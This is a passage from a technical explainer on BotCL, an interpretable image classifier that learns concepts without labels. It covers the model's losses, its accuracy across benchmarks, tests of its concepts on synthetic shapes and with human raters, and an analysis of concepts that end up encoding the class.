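Attention that sums to 0.1 gives an activation $t$ of 0.10, and attention that sums to 2.0 gives 0.96. Between these sums, $t$ depends on how much of the picture the concept occupies. One cell with attention 0.5 gives 0.46, two such cells give 0.76 and four give 0.96, so a bird's head may get a higher activation in a close-up than in a distant shot. Weak attention spread over the whole picture can also give the same activation as strong attention in a small region. For example, attention of 0.04 in all 49 cells adds up to 1.96 and again gives 0.96.

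The last step is a linear classifier, $s = Wt$, with no constant term, so an image with no active concepts gets a score of zero for every class. For one photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird, the attention for the two most important concepts fell on the breast and the head.

This design also removes most of SENN's freedom to mix concepts. The matrix in the SENN example turns the activations $(1,\ 1)$ into $(2,\ 1)$, but no BotCL activation can exceed 1. If the activations are all 0 or 1 and every combination of them occurs, the only linear mixtures that keep them at 0 or 1 are reorderings of the concepts. Real images don't show every combination, so some mixing remains possible. The argument also doesn't exclude a unit that responds to "yellow head or striped wing", because its activation can also be 0 or 1.

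### Two substitutes for concept labels, compared

Both versions of BotCL train on a standard classification loss $\ell_{\mathrm{cls}}$ plus one of two losses that take the place of concept labels. The reconstruction version averages the decoder's squared pixel error over a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of training images:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rec}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}} \lVert D(t) - x\rVert^2.$$

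The contrastive version has no decoder and compares images in pairs. It first rescales the activations to $\hat t = 2t - 1$, so that an absent concept counts as −1 and a present one as +1. For two images with near-binary activations, the dot product $\hat t^\top \hat t'$ is then roughly the number of concepts on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree. The loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{pair}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum \alpha(y,y')\,\log J, \qquad J = \begin{cases}\sigma(\hat t^\top \hat t') & \text{if } y = y'\\[2pt] 1-\sigma(\hat t^\top \hat t') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

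where $y$ and $y'$ are the class labels of the two images.

Suppose there are four concepts and two photographs agree on three of them. The dot product is $3 - 1 = 2$, and $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. If both photographs show the same species, the pair adds $-\log 0.88 = 0.13$ to the loss before weighting. If they show different species, it adds $-\log 0.12 = 2.13$. Two sparrows of different species that share most of their visible features therefore incur a large penalty when the concepts record those features accurately. At its extreme, the loss favours a pattern that identifies the class over a list of parts.

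The weight $\alpha$ balances same-class and different-class pairs, because most pairs in a batch come from different classes. A same-class pair gets a weight equal to the share of different-class pairs, and vice versa. With 10 same-class pairs and 990 different-class pairs, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, so each group has a total weight of 9.9.

The contrastive loss uses class labels to decide which images match, so it adds no information beyond what the classification loss already uses. However, it acts directly on the activations and requires them to be similar across a class, whereas the classification loss only requires that some set of weights $W$ give the correct class the highest score.

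### Three more penalties

Neither of these losses measures what a concept looks like. BotCL adds two penalties that do, both using the concept feature $v_\kappa = F a_\kappa$. This feature is the sum of the image features weighted by the attention, and it describes the region where the model found concept $\kappa$.

The first, individual consistency, applies to images in which the concept is fairly active, meaning above its average for the batch. If $\mathcal{H}_\kappa$ is the set of their concept features, the loss is

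$$\ell_{\mathrm{con}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_\kappa \sum_{v_\kappa, v'_\kappa} \frac{\mathrm{sim}(v_\kappa, v'_\kappa)}{|\mathcal{H}_\kappa|(|\mathcal{H}_\kappa|-1)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A concept that fires on a beak in one photograph and on reeds in another raises this loss. But the comparison is between backbone features, and two regions with similar features may have nothing in common that a person would notice.

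Mutual distinctiveness works between concepts. BotCL adds up the features in $\mathcal{H}_\kappa$ to get one vector $\bar v_\kappa$ per concept and penalises concepts whose vectors are alike:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{dis}} = \sum_{\kappa,\kappa'} \frac{\mathrm{sim}(\bar v_\kappa, \bar v_{\kappa'})}{k(k-1)}$$

Two concepts that both mark the wing incur a large penalty because their vectors are similar. A wing concept and a foot concept incur little penalty, even if they always activate in the same photographs, because wings and feet have different features. So the penalty keeps concepts visually distinct, but they may still give the classifier the same information.

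The quantization loss pushes the activations towards 0 or 1:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{qua}} = \frac{1}{k|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}} \big\lVert\, |\hat t| - \mathbf{1} \,\big\rVert^2$$

An activation of 0.5 costs 1, and one of 0.9 costs only 0.04. Near-binary activations make for simpler explanations, since a reader can treat a concept as present or absent. The full training loss is

$$L = \ell_{\mathrm{cls}} + \lambda_R\,\ell_R + \lambda_{\mathrm{con}}\,\ell_{\mathrm{con}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{dis}}\,\ell_{\mathrm{dis}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{qua}}\,\ell_{\mathrm{qua}},$$

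where $\ell_R$ is either the reconstruction or the contrastive loss. The default weights are 0.1 for $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{qua}}$, 0.05 for $\lambda_{\mathrm{dis}}$ and 0.01 for $\lambda_{\mathrm{con}}$.

### Why a decoder suits digits and not photographs

Twenty near-binary concepts can carry about 20 bits, enough for roughly a million patterns, but in practice they may carry much less. In one model that Wang and colleagues trained on MNIST, only eight of the 20 concepts ever activated, which allows at most 256 patterns if activations are strictly on or off.

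Even this can be enough for handwritten digits. When several images share the same activations, the decoder produces the same output for all of them, and the output with the smallest squared error is their pixel-by-pixel average. The average of many centred 7s is a slightly blurred 7. The decoder's weights store the layout, so the concepts only have to indicate which strokes to draw. The position embedding also helps because it lets a concept encode where a stroke ends, such as at the bottom.

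Birds may face left or right, sit or fly, and fill the frame or a corner of it, so the average of photographs that share a yellow head and black wings is blurry. Using 50 concepts helps little, because a cropped photograph has 150,528 colour values and 50 bits cannot specify their arrangement. BotCL also sums the attention over all positions, which discards much of the information about where each part was. During training, Wang and colleagues randomly flipped photographs left to right. A head concept should have the same activation for a photograph and its mirror image, but the decoder would need different activations to reconstruct both.

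The reconstruction loss therefore pushes concepts learned from photographs to record whatever most reduces the pixel error, probably the colour and brightness of large areas. The classification loss shapes the same 50 numbers, so the two losses compete.

### Accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST, CUB, the first 200 classes of ImageNet and a set of artificial images of coloured shapes. The shapes dataset uses 15 shapes, five of which determine an image's classes. Logical rules such as "contains shape 2 or shape 5" define the 15 classes, and an image can belong to several of them.

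The baseline in the table is the plain network with a linear classifier. ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing its patches with learned prototypical parts, and it needs many more parts than BotCL needs concepts. The *k*-means and PCA rows show results for concepts extracted from the backbone's features with these two standard methods of summarising data, without training the concepts for the task.

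| Model | MNIST | CUB | Shapes | ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.988 | 0.731 | 0.999 | 0.786 |
| BotCL, contrast | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.998 | 0.795 |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 0.983 | 0.693 | 0.785 | 0.720 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.981 | 0.725 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
| SENN | 0.985 | 0.642 | 0.984 | 0.673 |
| *k*-means | 0.781 | 0.063 | 0.747 | 0.427 |
| PCA | 0.653 | 0.044 | 0.645 | 0.139 |

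With the contrastive loss, BotCL slightly outperformed the plain network on both photograph datasets, even though it classified each photograph from only 50 numbers. The difference on CUB is 0.9 percentage points, or about 52 of the 5,794 test photographs, which is not much more than chance variation in the test set would produce. It is safer to conclude that the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here. With reconstruction instead of the contrastive loss, accuracy was 4.7 points lower on CUB and 7.5 points lower on ImageNet.

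The shapes data are a good test of the layout explanation because the images are much simpler than photographs but have no fixed arrangement. Each shape can appear in any of 49 places and seven colours. Specifying the place and colour of two shapes takes about 17 bits, and BotCL had only 15 near-binary concepts for this task. Reconstruction reached only 0.785, against 0.998 for contrast. SENN also has a reconstruction loss and scored 0.984, but its activations are not pushed towards 0 or 1 and its relevance network has separate access to the image.

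Wang and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is useful only when concepts are strongly tied to positions. Their MNIST result fits this but is weak evidence that reconstruction is better for digits, since accuracies of 0.983 and 0.980 differ by 30 images in 10,000.

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) retrained both versions as baselines for their own model in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*. They ran every model three times on seven tasks, with ResNet-18 and with a vision transformer (ViT), a newer and stronger type of backbone. The table gives accuracy in per cent for CUB, with 112 concepts, and for Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), with 30 concepts.

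| Dataset and backbone | BotCL, reconstruction | BotCL, contrast | SENN | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 20.1 | 51.1 | 44.8 | 68.0 |
| CUB, ViT | 35.8 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 78.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 6.6 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ViT | 5.4 | 64.0 | 66.3 | 73.0 |

The contrastive loss beat the reconstruction loss on all seven tasks with both backbones, so its advantage on photographs seems reliable. The claim that BotCL loses no accuracy is less well supported. In these runs, it scored 17 points below the unrestricted network on CUB with ResNet-18, and 24 points below on Tiny ImageNet. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, but De Santis and colleagues also blame the design, because using a single number per concept limits how much information reaches the classifier.

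Their results also weaken the case for reconstruction on digits. In classifying digits as even or odd with ResNet-18, the reconstruction version scored 88.1% and the contrastive version scored 98.0%. In adding two digits, they scored 17.7% and 44.8%, and the reconstruction version's score varied by about 11 points between runs. BotCL's reconstructed images also had larger errors than SENN's in all seven tasks, which would be expected if near-binary activations give the decoder too little information.

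BotCL seems sensitive to how it is trained. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (Hong, Park and Pavlic, 2023) reports that BotCL scored only 56.9%, with an uncertainty of 10 points, when sorting small photographs into 20 broad categories, while five prototype-based models scored between 81.7% and 83.9%. *Enhancing Bottleneck Concept Learning in Image Classification* (Cheng, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares an author with the original, reports results much closer to the published figures, with 0.725 on CUB and 0.768 on ImageNet using 20 concepts. Another table in the same paper lists 0.773 for BotCL on CUB.

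### What the accuracy depends on

Wang and colleagues changed one setting at a time and found that the contrastive loss almost always raised accuracy, by a large margin on CUB and the shapes data and by less on ImageNet. They found this interesting because the contrastive loss uses the same labels as the classification loss. They suggest that it helps most when training images are scarce. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, while the ImageNet subset has well over a thousand per class.

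The consistency and distinctiveness losses hardly affected accuracy on the two photograph datasets, CUB and ImageNet, apart from a slight drop on CUB when their weights were zero. Large weights made training fail. The researchers measured only accuracy in these experiments, so the results don't show whether the losses improved the bird concepts. Concepts trained with quite different weights for these losses can classify about equally well, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the concepts are consistent or distinct. On the shapes data, one concept usually covered several shapes.

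Raising the weight of the quantization loss made the accuracy worse. Wang and colleagues explain that the activations encode extra information, such as the area a concept occupies, which disappears as the values approach 0 or 1. Very large weights may also leave the network with almost no gradient to learn from. The classifier therefore benefits from values between "absent" and "present", which someone reading the explanation as a checklist would ignore. Whether this counts as leakage depends on what the concept means. The size of a head in the frame is not part of the meaning of "yellow head", but it might help separate two species that are usually photographed at different distances.

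The number of concepts has to suit the dataset, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. Too few concepts lowered the accuracy. According to the *Supplementary Materials*, the best numbers were 100 concepts for the ten digits, 150 for 50 bird species and 100 for 50 ImageNet classes, and training failed at 300 or more. The main experiments used far fewer concepts, either 20 or 50. With 150 concepts for 50 species, there are three per species, so species no longer have to share concepts, and a person has 150 sets of example images to look through. Larger numbers also produce finer-grained concepts, according to the supplement.

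Accuracy also declines as the number of classes grows. With 50 concepts, BotCL kept up with the plain network on ImageNet subsets of up to 200 classes and fell behind on larger ones. Training probably has trouble finding 50 concepts that serve so many classes at once. There are enough patterns to tell the classes apart, since 50 on-or-off units have about a quadrillion. The supplement suggests that more concepts may help, but the failures at 300 concepts limit how many can be added.

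Many concepts also go unused. Besides the 12 inactive units on MNIST, Cheng and colleagues found that three of BotCL's 20 concepts never activated on CUB and that several others activated for only two to four images. They added a loss that compares two versions of the same image's features, one with some features randomly removed. All 20 concepts then activated, but accuracy rose by only 0.001 on CUB and 0.002 on ImageNet.

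### Switching a concept off

Because the decoder receives only the activations, a researcher can set one of them to zero and see what the decoder draws. Wang and colleagues did this on MNIST with the reconstruction version. They found that 0 and 9 shared three of the five most frequently active concepts. The difference was a concept located at the lower end of the 9's vertical stroke. When they set its activation to zero, the decoder drew something like a 0 instead of the 9.

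Another concept marked the absence of a stroke. It was active for 7s and seemed to attend to the place where the missing stroke would have closed a circle. When the researchers switched it off, a loop appeared at the top of the redrawn 7, which then looked more like a 9. The supplement shows the same change for a series of 7s. A concept can represent a missing stroke because the decoder can learn to draw a loop either when a unit is on or when it is off, with the same reconstruction error.

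These pictures are weaker evidence of what a concept means than they seem. If the codes for a 0 and a 9 differ only in one activation, switching it off turns the code for a 9 into the code for a 0, and a decoder trained on both will draw a 0, even if the unit responds to the 9 as a whole rather than to the stroke. The evidence linking the unit to the stroke comes from the attention map instead. A more direct test would be to erase the stroke from the original image and check whether the activation falls.

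The contrastive version has no decoder, so Wang and colleagues used image retrieval to examine the bird concepts. For a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird, they found the eight images with the most similar activations, measured by $\hat t^\top\hat t'$, and then repeated the search with one concept switched off. More black-headed birds appeared when they switched off the concept for the yellow head, but switching off a concept for feet didn't change the results.

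Both results follow from how similarity is calculated. Switching a concept off changes its entry in $\hat t$ from +1 to −1, so every image that has the concept loses 2 points of similarity and every image that lacks it gains 2. For the yellow head, this moves black-headed birds up by 4 points relative to yellow-headed ones. Nearly all the bird photographs activate the feet concept, so they lose the same 2 points and their order doesn't change. For the same reason, the feet concept does little to separate the species. It is mildly encouraging that BotCL learned it anyway, since the contrastive loss does not reward learning something that most species share.

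The supplement also tests whether the attention maps cover the image regions that matter for the prediction. It merges the maps of all the concepts into one heat map, weighting each by its relevance score for the correct class. One test adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance, and a good heat map makes the network's confidence rise quickly. On CUB, BotCL scored 0.718 on this test, compared with 0.712 for Grad-CAM and 0.731 for the best of six heat-map methods. Adding faint noise to the image changed BotCL's map less than the others. The comparison is imperfect because the other methods explained a plain ResNet, while BotCL's maps explained BotCL. Still, the merged map seems to locate the important pixels about as well as an ordinary heat map.

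## Tests of BotCL's concepts with known shapes and with people

Quite different sets of concepts can classify equally well, so BotCL's accuracy doesn't show whether its concepts stand for things a person would recognise. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives the example of a toy dataset with two classes and 15 possible yes-or-no concepts. A classifier needs at least three of these concepts, and seven different combinations classify the data accurately. A bird classifier might do as well with "dark upper body" as with "black wing". Wang and colleagues therefore argue that a single predefined list of concepts isn't enough to grade the ones a model discovers. They tested BotCL on artificial images for which they knew what determined the classes, and asked people to describe the concepts it learned from digits and birds.

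### Images built from known shapes

The artificial images show coloured shapes, and Wang and colleagues also used them to compare accuracy. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) designed them for *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. Each of the 15 shapes has a 50% chance of appearing in an image. Shapes 1 to 5 determine the 15 class labels, and the other ten shapes are distractions. One label depends only on shape 3, and another requires exactly one of shapes 2 and 3.

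Wang and colleagues regenerated the images, 18,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They placed each shape in its own cell of a 7 by 7 grid that matches the grid of the backbone's feature map, so they could check whether a concept's attention fell on a particular shape.

The *Supplementary Materials* define the measures. A concept's area consists of all pixels where its attention exceeds 0.2. The concept covers a shape in an image if this area includes more than 90% of the shape's cell. The coverage of shape $s$ by concept $\kappa$ is then the share of images containing the shape in which the concept covers it:

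$$\mathrm{Cov}_{s\kappa} = \mathbb{E}[h_{s\kappa}],$$

where $h_{s\kappa}$ is 1 if the concept covers the shape and 0 otherwise.

The main paper describes coverage differently, with an attention threshold of 0.9 and an average over only the images in which the concept is active. Because the two definitions average over different images, a concept that activates for only a tenth of the crosses, but always covers the cross when it does, has a coverage of 0.1 by the supplement's definition and 1.0 by the main paper's. The rest of this section follows the supplement because it gives the full formulas.

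The next step pairs each of the five relevant shapes with a concept so that the total coverage is as high as possible. If $A$ is the resulting set of pairs, the first two measures are

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(s,\kappa)\in A}\mathrm{Cov}_{s\kappa}, \qquad \text{Purity} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(s,\kappa)\in A}\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{s\kappa}}{\sum_{s'}\mathrm{Cov}_{s'\kappa}}.$$

Completeness is high when the concepts reliably find their shapes. Purity is high when they leave the other relevant shapes alone. Distinctiveness compares the matched concepts with each other. For every pair in the set $O$ of such pairs, it adds up the differences in coverage over the five shapes:

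$$\text{Distinctiveness} = \frac{1}{5|O|}\sum_{(\kappa,\kappa')\in O}\sum_s \big|\mathrm{Cov}_{s\kappa}-\mathrm{Cov}_{s\kappa'}\big|$$

Here is a smaller example with three shapes and three concepts.

| Concept | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The best pairing is A with shape 1, B with shape 2 and C with shape 3. Completeness is $(0.9+0.8+0.4)/3 = 0.70$. The purities of the three concepts are $0.9/1.0 = 0.9$, $0.8/1.6 = 0.5$ and $0.4/0.4 = 1$, which average 0.80. Concept C is perfectly pure even though it detects its shape less than half the time. The differences between concepts are 0.8 for A and B, 1.4 for A and C, and 2.0 for B and C. They total 4.2, so distinctiveness, which averages over three shapes and three pairs, is $4.2/(3 \times 3) = 0.47$.

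None of these measures counts the ten distracting shapes, so a concept that covers shape 1 and several of them can still have a purity of 1. When there are 15 concepts, the measures also leave out the ten unmatched concepts.

*CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, defines purity differently. For each true concept, it compares the best match among the learned concepts with the second-best. A large gap means that one learned concept alone captures the true one. If coverage is the measure of agreement, shape 1 in the example would score poorly, because A covers it at 0.9 and B at 0.8. Two identical learned concepts that each cover only shape 1 would be pure by BotCL's definition but would have no gap.

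### Results against three other methods

Wang and colleagues compared the contrastive version of BotCL with three ways of finding concepts in features or networks that already exist.

- ACE, from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* by Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), cuts images of a class into segments at several resolutions and clusters the segments that a trained network represents similarly. It then ranks the clusters by their influence on the class score. It explains a finished classifier and doesn't classify images itself.
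- *k*-means sorts the backbone's features, taken cell by cell from all training images, into $k$ groups and uses the centre of each group as a concept. Attention is higher in cells whose features lie closer to the centre.
- PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions along which those features vary most. Attention depends on how closely a cell's features align with a direction, and opposite directions count as the same.

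| Measure | Number of concepts | BotCL | *k*-means | PCA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 5 | 0.618 | 0.630 | 0.458 | 0.662 |
| Completeness | 15 | 0.925 | 0.816 | 0.432 | 0.614 |
| Purity | 5 | 0.453 | 0.724 | 0.170 | 0.274 |
| Purity | 15 | 0.744 | 0.978 | 0.162 | 0.221 |
| Distinctiveness | 5 | 0.281 | 0.215 | 0.298 | 0.084 |
| Distinctiveness | 15 | 0.452 | 0.272 | 0.286 | 0.151 |
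| Accuracy | 5 | 0.835 | 0.652 | 0.571 | – |
| Accuracy | 15 | 0.998 | 0.747 | 0.645 | – |

With 15 concepts, BotCL scores best on every measure except purity. The supplement claims this lead for any number of concepts, but with five, ACE and *k*-means have higher completeness and PCA has higher distinctiveness. To do well, BotCL needed three times as many concepts as there were relevant shapes. Nobody knows the number of relevant parts in real photographs, so a developer can't use that ratio to choose the number of concepts in advance.

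If accuracy is an average over the 15 labels, as the low scores suggest, always guessing the more common answer for each class would be right about 64% of the time. PCA with 15 concepts does no better. A concept that covered all five shapes equally would have a purity of 0.2, and both PCA purity scores are lower.

The concepts found by *k*-means almost always cover a single shape, which means that the backbone's features already separate the shapes well. But its accuracy of 0.747 isn't far above guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to *k*-means not optimising its concepts for classification. The way they compute activations may also contribute. Under *k*-means every cell has some positive attention, including blank ones, and adding up 49 such values could make it harder to tell an image with a shape from one without it.

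The attention threshold of 0.2 also complicates the comparison because it isn't equally strict for all three methods. BotCL trains its attention to be near zero where a concept is absent, whereas *k*-means and PCA calculate theirs from distances and angles. A different threshold might change the completeness and purity scores.

### Why one concept covers several shapes

Most of BotCL's concepts covered more than one shape. A concept that covers two shapes equally has a purity of 0.5, so the average purity of 0.744 is consistent with about half of the five matched concepts covering one shape and the rest covering two.

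The class rules give BotCL a reason to merge shapes. Its final classifier is linear, and a linear classifier can't compute "exactly one of shapes 2 and 3" from one unit per shape. If both shapes count in favour of the class, an image with both gets the highest score of all, although it doesn't belong to the class. Adding a unit $u$ that responds to either shape solves the problem. With $a$ and $b$ as the units for the two shapes, the score

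$$2u - a - b$$

is $2-1=1$ when one shape is present, $2-2=0$ when both are, and 0 when neither is. BotCL can learn such a unit easily, because its activation levels off near 1 and barely distinguishes between one attended shape and two.

Five of the 15 rules involve an "exactly one" condition of this kind, and a linear classifier also can't represent a sixth, "shapes 2 and 3, or shapes 4 and 5". A calculation over all combinations of shapes shows that five perfect on-or-off concepts, one per shape, would allow an average accuracy of at most about 0.93. BotCL reached 0.998, so at least some of its concepts must carry information about combinations. In this test, therefore, raising purity can lower accuracy, and the rules may partly explain the merged concepts. Bird species probably depend less on such conditions.

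Yeh and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their method also learns concepts that suffice for a network's predictions, but it passes them through another network with 500 hidden units, which can compute "exactly one" by itself. They showed people the image patches closest to each of five concepts and asked which shape the patches had in common. All eight people who saw their method's concepts identified all five shapes. The average was 3 out of 5 for ACE and just under 4 for *k*-means and PCA. People failed with the other methods because several concepts showed the same shape, one concept showed two shapes in every example, or the highlighted shape was irrelevant to the classes. The comparison with BotCL is indirect, since Yeh and colleagues explained a network they had already trained.

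According to Wang and colleagues, BotCL's concept 8 covered only shape 3, while concepts 1 and 13 covered several shapes. Shape 3 is also the only shape that forms a class by itself, so the class labels directly indicated when it was present. A concept may cover only one shape because that shape happens to coincide with a label.

Merging also affects distinctiveness. Five perfect single-shape concepts would score 0.4, because any two of them differ on two of the five shapes. BotCL's higher score of 0.452 is possible only if some concepts cover several shapes. A higher distinctiveness score therefore doesn't always mean a cleaner set of concepts.

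On the shapes data, Wang and colleagues found that changing the weights of BotCL's consistency and distinctiveness losses moved the measures as intended, while accuracy changed relatively little. This is better evidence for the losses than the bird experiments, which measured only accuracy. But at the default weights, most concepts still covered several shapes. The distinctiveness loss doesn't penalise a concept for covering both shape 2 and shape 3 as long as no other concept has the same mixture. The consistency loss penalises a concept that marks different shapes in different images, but its default weight is small. Pushing activations harder towards 0 or 1 worsened both accuracy and the three measures.

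### Asking people to describe the concepts

For real images, Wang and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk. Twenty participants assessed each of the eight MNIST digit concepts that ever activated, and 30 assessed each of the 20 CUB bird concepts from a model trained on 50 species. Participants looked at images that strongly activated a concept, with the attended region highlighted, and chose words for the concept from a fixed vocabulary, or "None of them" if they saw nothing consistent.

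For digits, the vocabulary combined three positions with eight shapes, such as "lower" with "the end of a slanted vertical line". For birds, it had terms for body parts, colours, textures, actions and backgrounds. The researchers preferred a fixed list because free-form descriptions are hard to compare.

They summarised the answers in three measures:

- **Concept discovery rate** is the share of answers other than "None of them".
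- **Concept consistency** is the share of pairs of participants who chose the same term. For example, if 15 of 20 participants choose one term and the other five all choose different ones, 105 of the 190 pairs agree, which gives 0.55. The actual score also weights the groups of terms and discounts for "None of them".
- **Mutual information between concepts** measures how similar the answers are for different concepts. It is high when people describe several concepts in the same way, so lower is better.

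The discount in the supplement's consistency formula seems to be a misprint. As written, the formula gives a score of zero whenever nobody answers "None of them". Nobody gave that answer for the hand-annotated digit concepts, which have a discovery rate of 1.000, but their consistency is reported as 0.838.

The researchers used two controls. For the hand-annotated concepts, they chose terms from the vocabulary, found ten images for each term and highlighted the matching regions. For the other control, they highlighted random regions in random images.

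| Dataset | Concepts | Discovery rate | Consistency | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hand-annotated | 1.000 | 0.838 | 0.071 |
| MNIST | BotCL | 0.825 | 0.581 | 0.199 |
| MNIST | Random | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.438 |
| CUB | Hand-annotated | 0.949 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| CUB | BotCL | 0.874 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| CUB | Random | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.574 |

Wang and colleagues describe BotCL's scores as close to those for manual annotation. That is fair for the discovery rate and consistency on birds. On digits, the gap in consistency is larger, and results varied by concept. Most participants couldn't identify one of the eight concepts because its highlights were too faint to notice.

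The evidence that people could tell the bird concepts apart is weak. BotCL's mutual information of 0.549 is closer to the random control (0.574) than to the hand-annotated one (0.512). Even the hand-annotated concepts did little better than random, so the measure may not be sensitive enough for this vocabulary. People also described BotCL's bird concepts mostly with the same few terms, especially "wing", "leg", "black" and "perching", which makes the twenty concepts hard to use as separate reasons.

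The choice of vocabulary may have raised the agreement. Terms such as "a white-black-white pattern" are so specific that the researchers probably wrote them with the learned concepts in mind. Ghorbani and colleagues ran a more open test of ACE, asking 30 people to describe each set of image segments in one word of their own. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. In the same study, people picked the odd one out among six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled ones. Yet ACE's concepts had a purity below 0.3 on the artificial shapes. The two tests used different images, but the results suggest that a concept's examples can look coherent to people even when the concept isn't tied to one element.

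### From highlighted regions to activations

Participants' agreement on a phrase is good evidence that the highlighted regions have something visible in common, because random highlights don't produce such agreement. But participants saw only images with strong activations, while the classifier uses a concept's activation in every image.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Judging a description by the top images shows only whether it fits those images, not whether it fits weaker activations or whether every image that matches the description activates the unit. For instance, a concept might activate most strongly on black wings, but also activate moderately on dark branches and fail to activate on the black wings of birds in flight. Oikarinen and colleagues propose measuring the correlation between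 a unit's activation and the presence of the described feature across all images.

Having three people rate every image in Oikarinen and colleagues' dataset would cost roughly $600 for one unit and one description. Raters also make mistakes. In a trial with clear-cut subjects such as lizards, Mechanical Turk raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a feature, raters with that error rate would correctly mark about nine of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. To reduce the cost, Oikarinen and colleagues show raters the images most likely to matter and combine several ratings of each.

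CUB's attribute labels make it possible to check bird concepts on more than the top images. De Santis and colleagues, who also compared BotCL's concepts with their own model's in a study with 72 people, matched learned concepts to these attributes. They scored the matches with F1, which is high only if a concept activates on most images with the attribute and on few without it. The contrastive version of BotCL scored 0.37 out of 1, and SENN scored 0.41. The concepts could still be meaningful despite these low scores, since a model may learn recognisable features that CUB doesn't label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also points out that many units have no single correct description, because they respond to several unrelated things or to an unnamed graphical pattern.

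The highlighted region may also be misleading. BotCL computes a concept's activation from its attention map, so the highlighted cells determine the activation, but each cell's features depend on much more of the picture than the small square highlighted on the map. Yeh and colleagues report that in VGG-16, another common backbone with a 7 by 7 grid, each cell draws on 164 by 164 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or just over half the picture. A concept that highlights a blackbird's wing, and that 30 people agree to call "black wing", may therefore also be responding to the yellow head.

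## When learned concepts encode the class instead of a part

If a wing unit also responds to the yellow head, the class labels are part of the cause, because training on them rewards any information about the species, from anywhere in the image. Three situations can produce similar activations but mean very different things to someone reading the explanation.

- A part may occur in only one class. If the yellow-headed blackbird is the only species in the dataset with a yellow head, a yellow-head unit activates for that species alone. It is still a useful concept, because a person can look at the head and check.
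- A unit may detect a class as a whole. It activates for yellow-headed blackbirds on any evidence, including posture or the reeds behind the bird. An explanation that cites it says only that the bird is a yellow-headed blackbird because it looks like one.
- Several units may form a class code, a pattern of activations that identifies the class although no single unit stands for a visible part or for one class.

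A concept can help identify a class without describing any visible feature. Suppose the 200 species in CUB are numbered and each number is written in binary with eight digits, so that species 5 is 00000101 and species 7 is 00000111. If each of eight concepts represents one digit, together they identify every species. But the concept for the last digit is active for all odd-numbered species, which have no visible feature in common.

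### Why accuracy cannot tell them apart

A linear classifier can identify every species from this code, even without a constant term. Each species gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{m}$ on each of its $m$ active concepts and zero on the rest. For an image of species 5, the score of species 5 is $2/\sqrt2 = 1.41$ and the score of species 7 is $2/\sqrt3 = 1.15$. For an image of species 7, the score of species 7 is 1.73 and the score of species 5 is 1.41. This weighting rule works for any set of distinct patterns that doesn't include the all-zero pattern.

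The backbone does the hard part of the task, recognising the species, and the concept layer only encodes the result. A model whose eight concepts represented real parts could reach the same accuracy if the species differed in those parts.

Concept annotations don't always expose the problem either. Saralajew and colleagues point out that with CUB's species-level labels, a model can score 100% on the concepts by recognising the species and predicting the attributes listed for it, even when the bird's legs are hidden.

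### What the contrastive loss favours on its own

BotCL's contrastive loss depends on two images only through the inner product $s = \hat t^\top \hat t'$ of their rescaled activations, which run from −1 for an absent concept to +1 for a present one. A pair from the same class adds $\log(1+e^{-s})$ to the loss, and a pair from different classes adds $\log(1+e^{s})$. Suppose this were the only loss, all classes were equally common, and the network could produce any activations for any image.

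Both penalty curves are convex (they bend upwards), so the penalty for an average inner product is never more than the average penalty. Replacing each image's activations with its class average therefore doesn't increase the average penalty for same-class or different-class pairs. The loss is thus lowest when all images of a class share one vector. With $k$ concepts, same-class pairs have the lowest penalty at an inner product of $s = k$, which requires every entry of that vector to be +1 or −1.

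Now let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be the vectors of the $n$ classes, all with entries of ±1. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

$$0 \le \Big\lVert \sum_i u_i \Big\rVert^2 = nk + \sum_{i\neq j} u_i^\top u_j .$$

The last sum has $n(n-1)$ terms, so the average inner product between classes is at least $-k/(n-1)$. Vectors with smaller entries are shorter, so their average cannot fall below this bound either. Because the loss is convex, the loss on different-class pairs is smallest when every inner product equals the bound.

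With four classes and three concepts, such a code exists:

| Class | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + |
| B | + | − | − |
| C | − | + | − |
| D | − | − | + |

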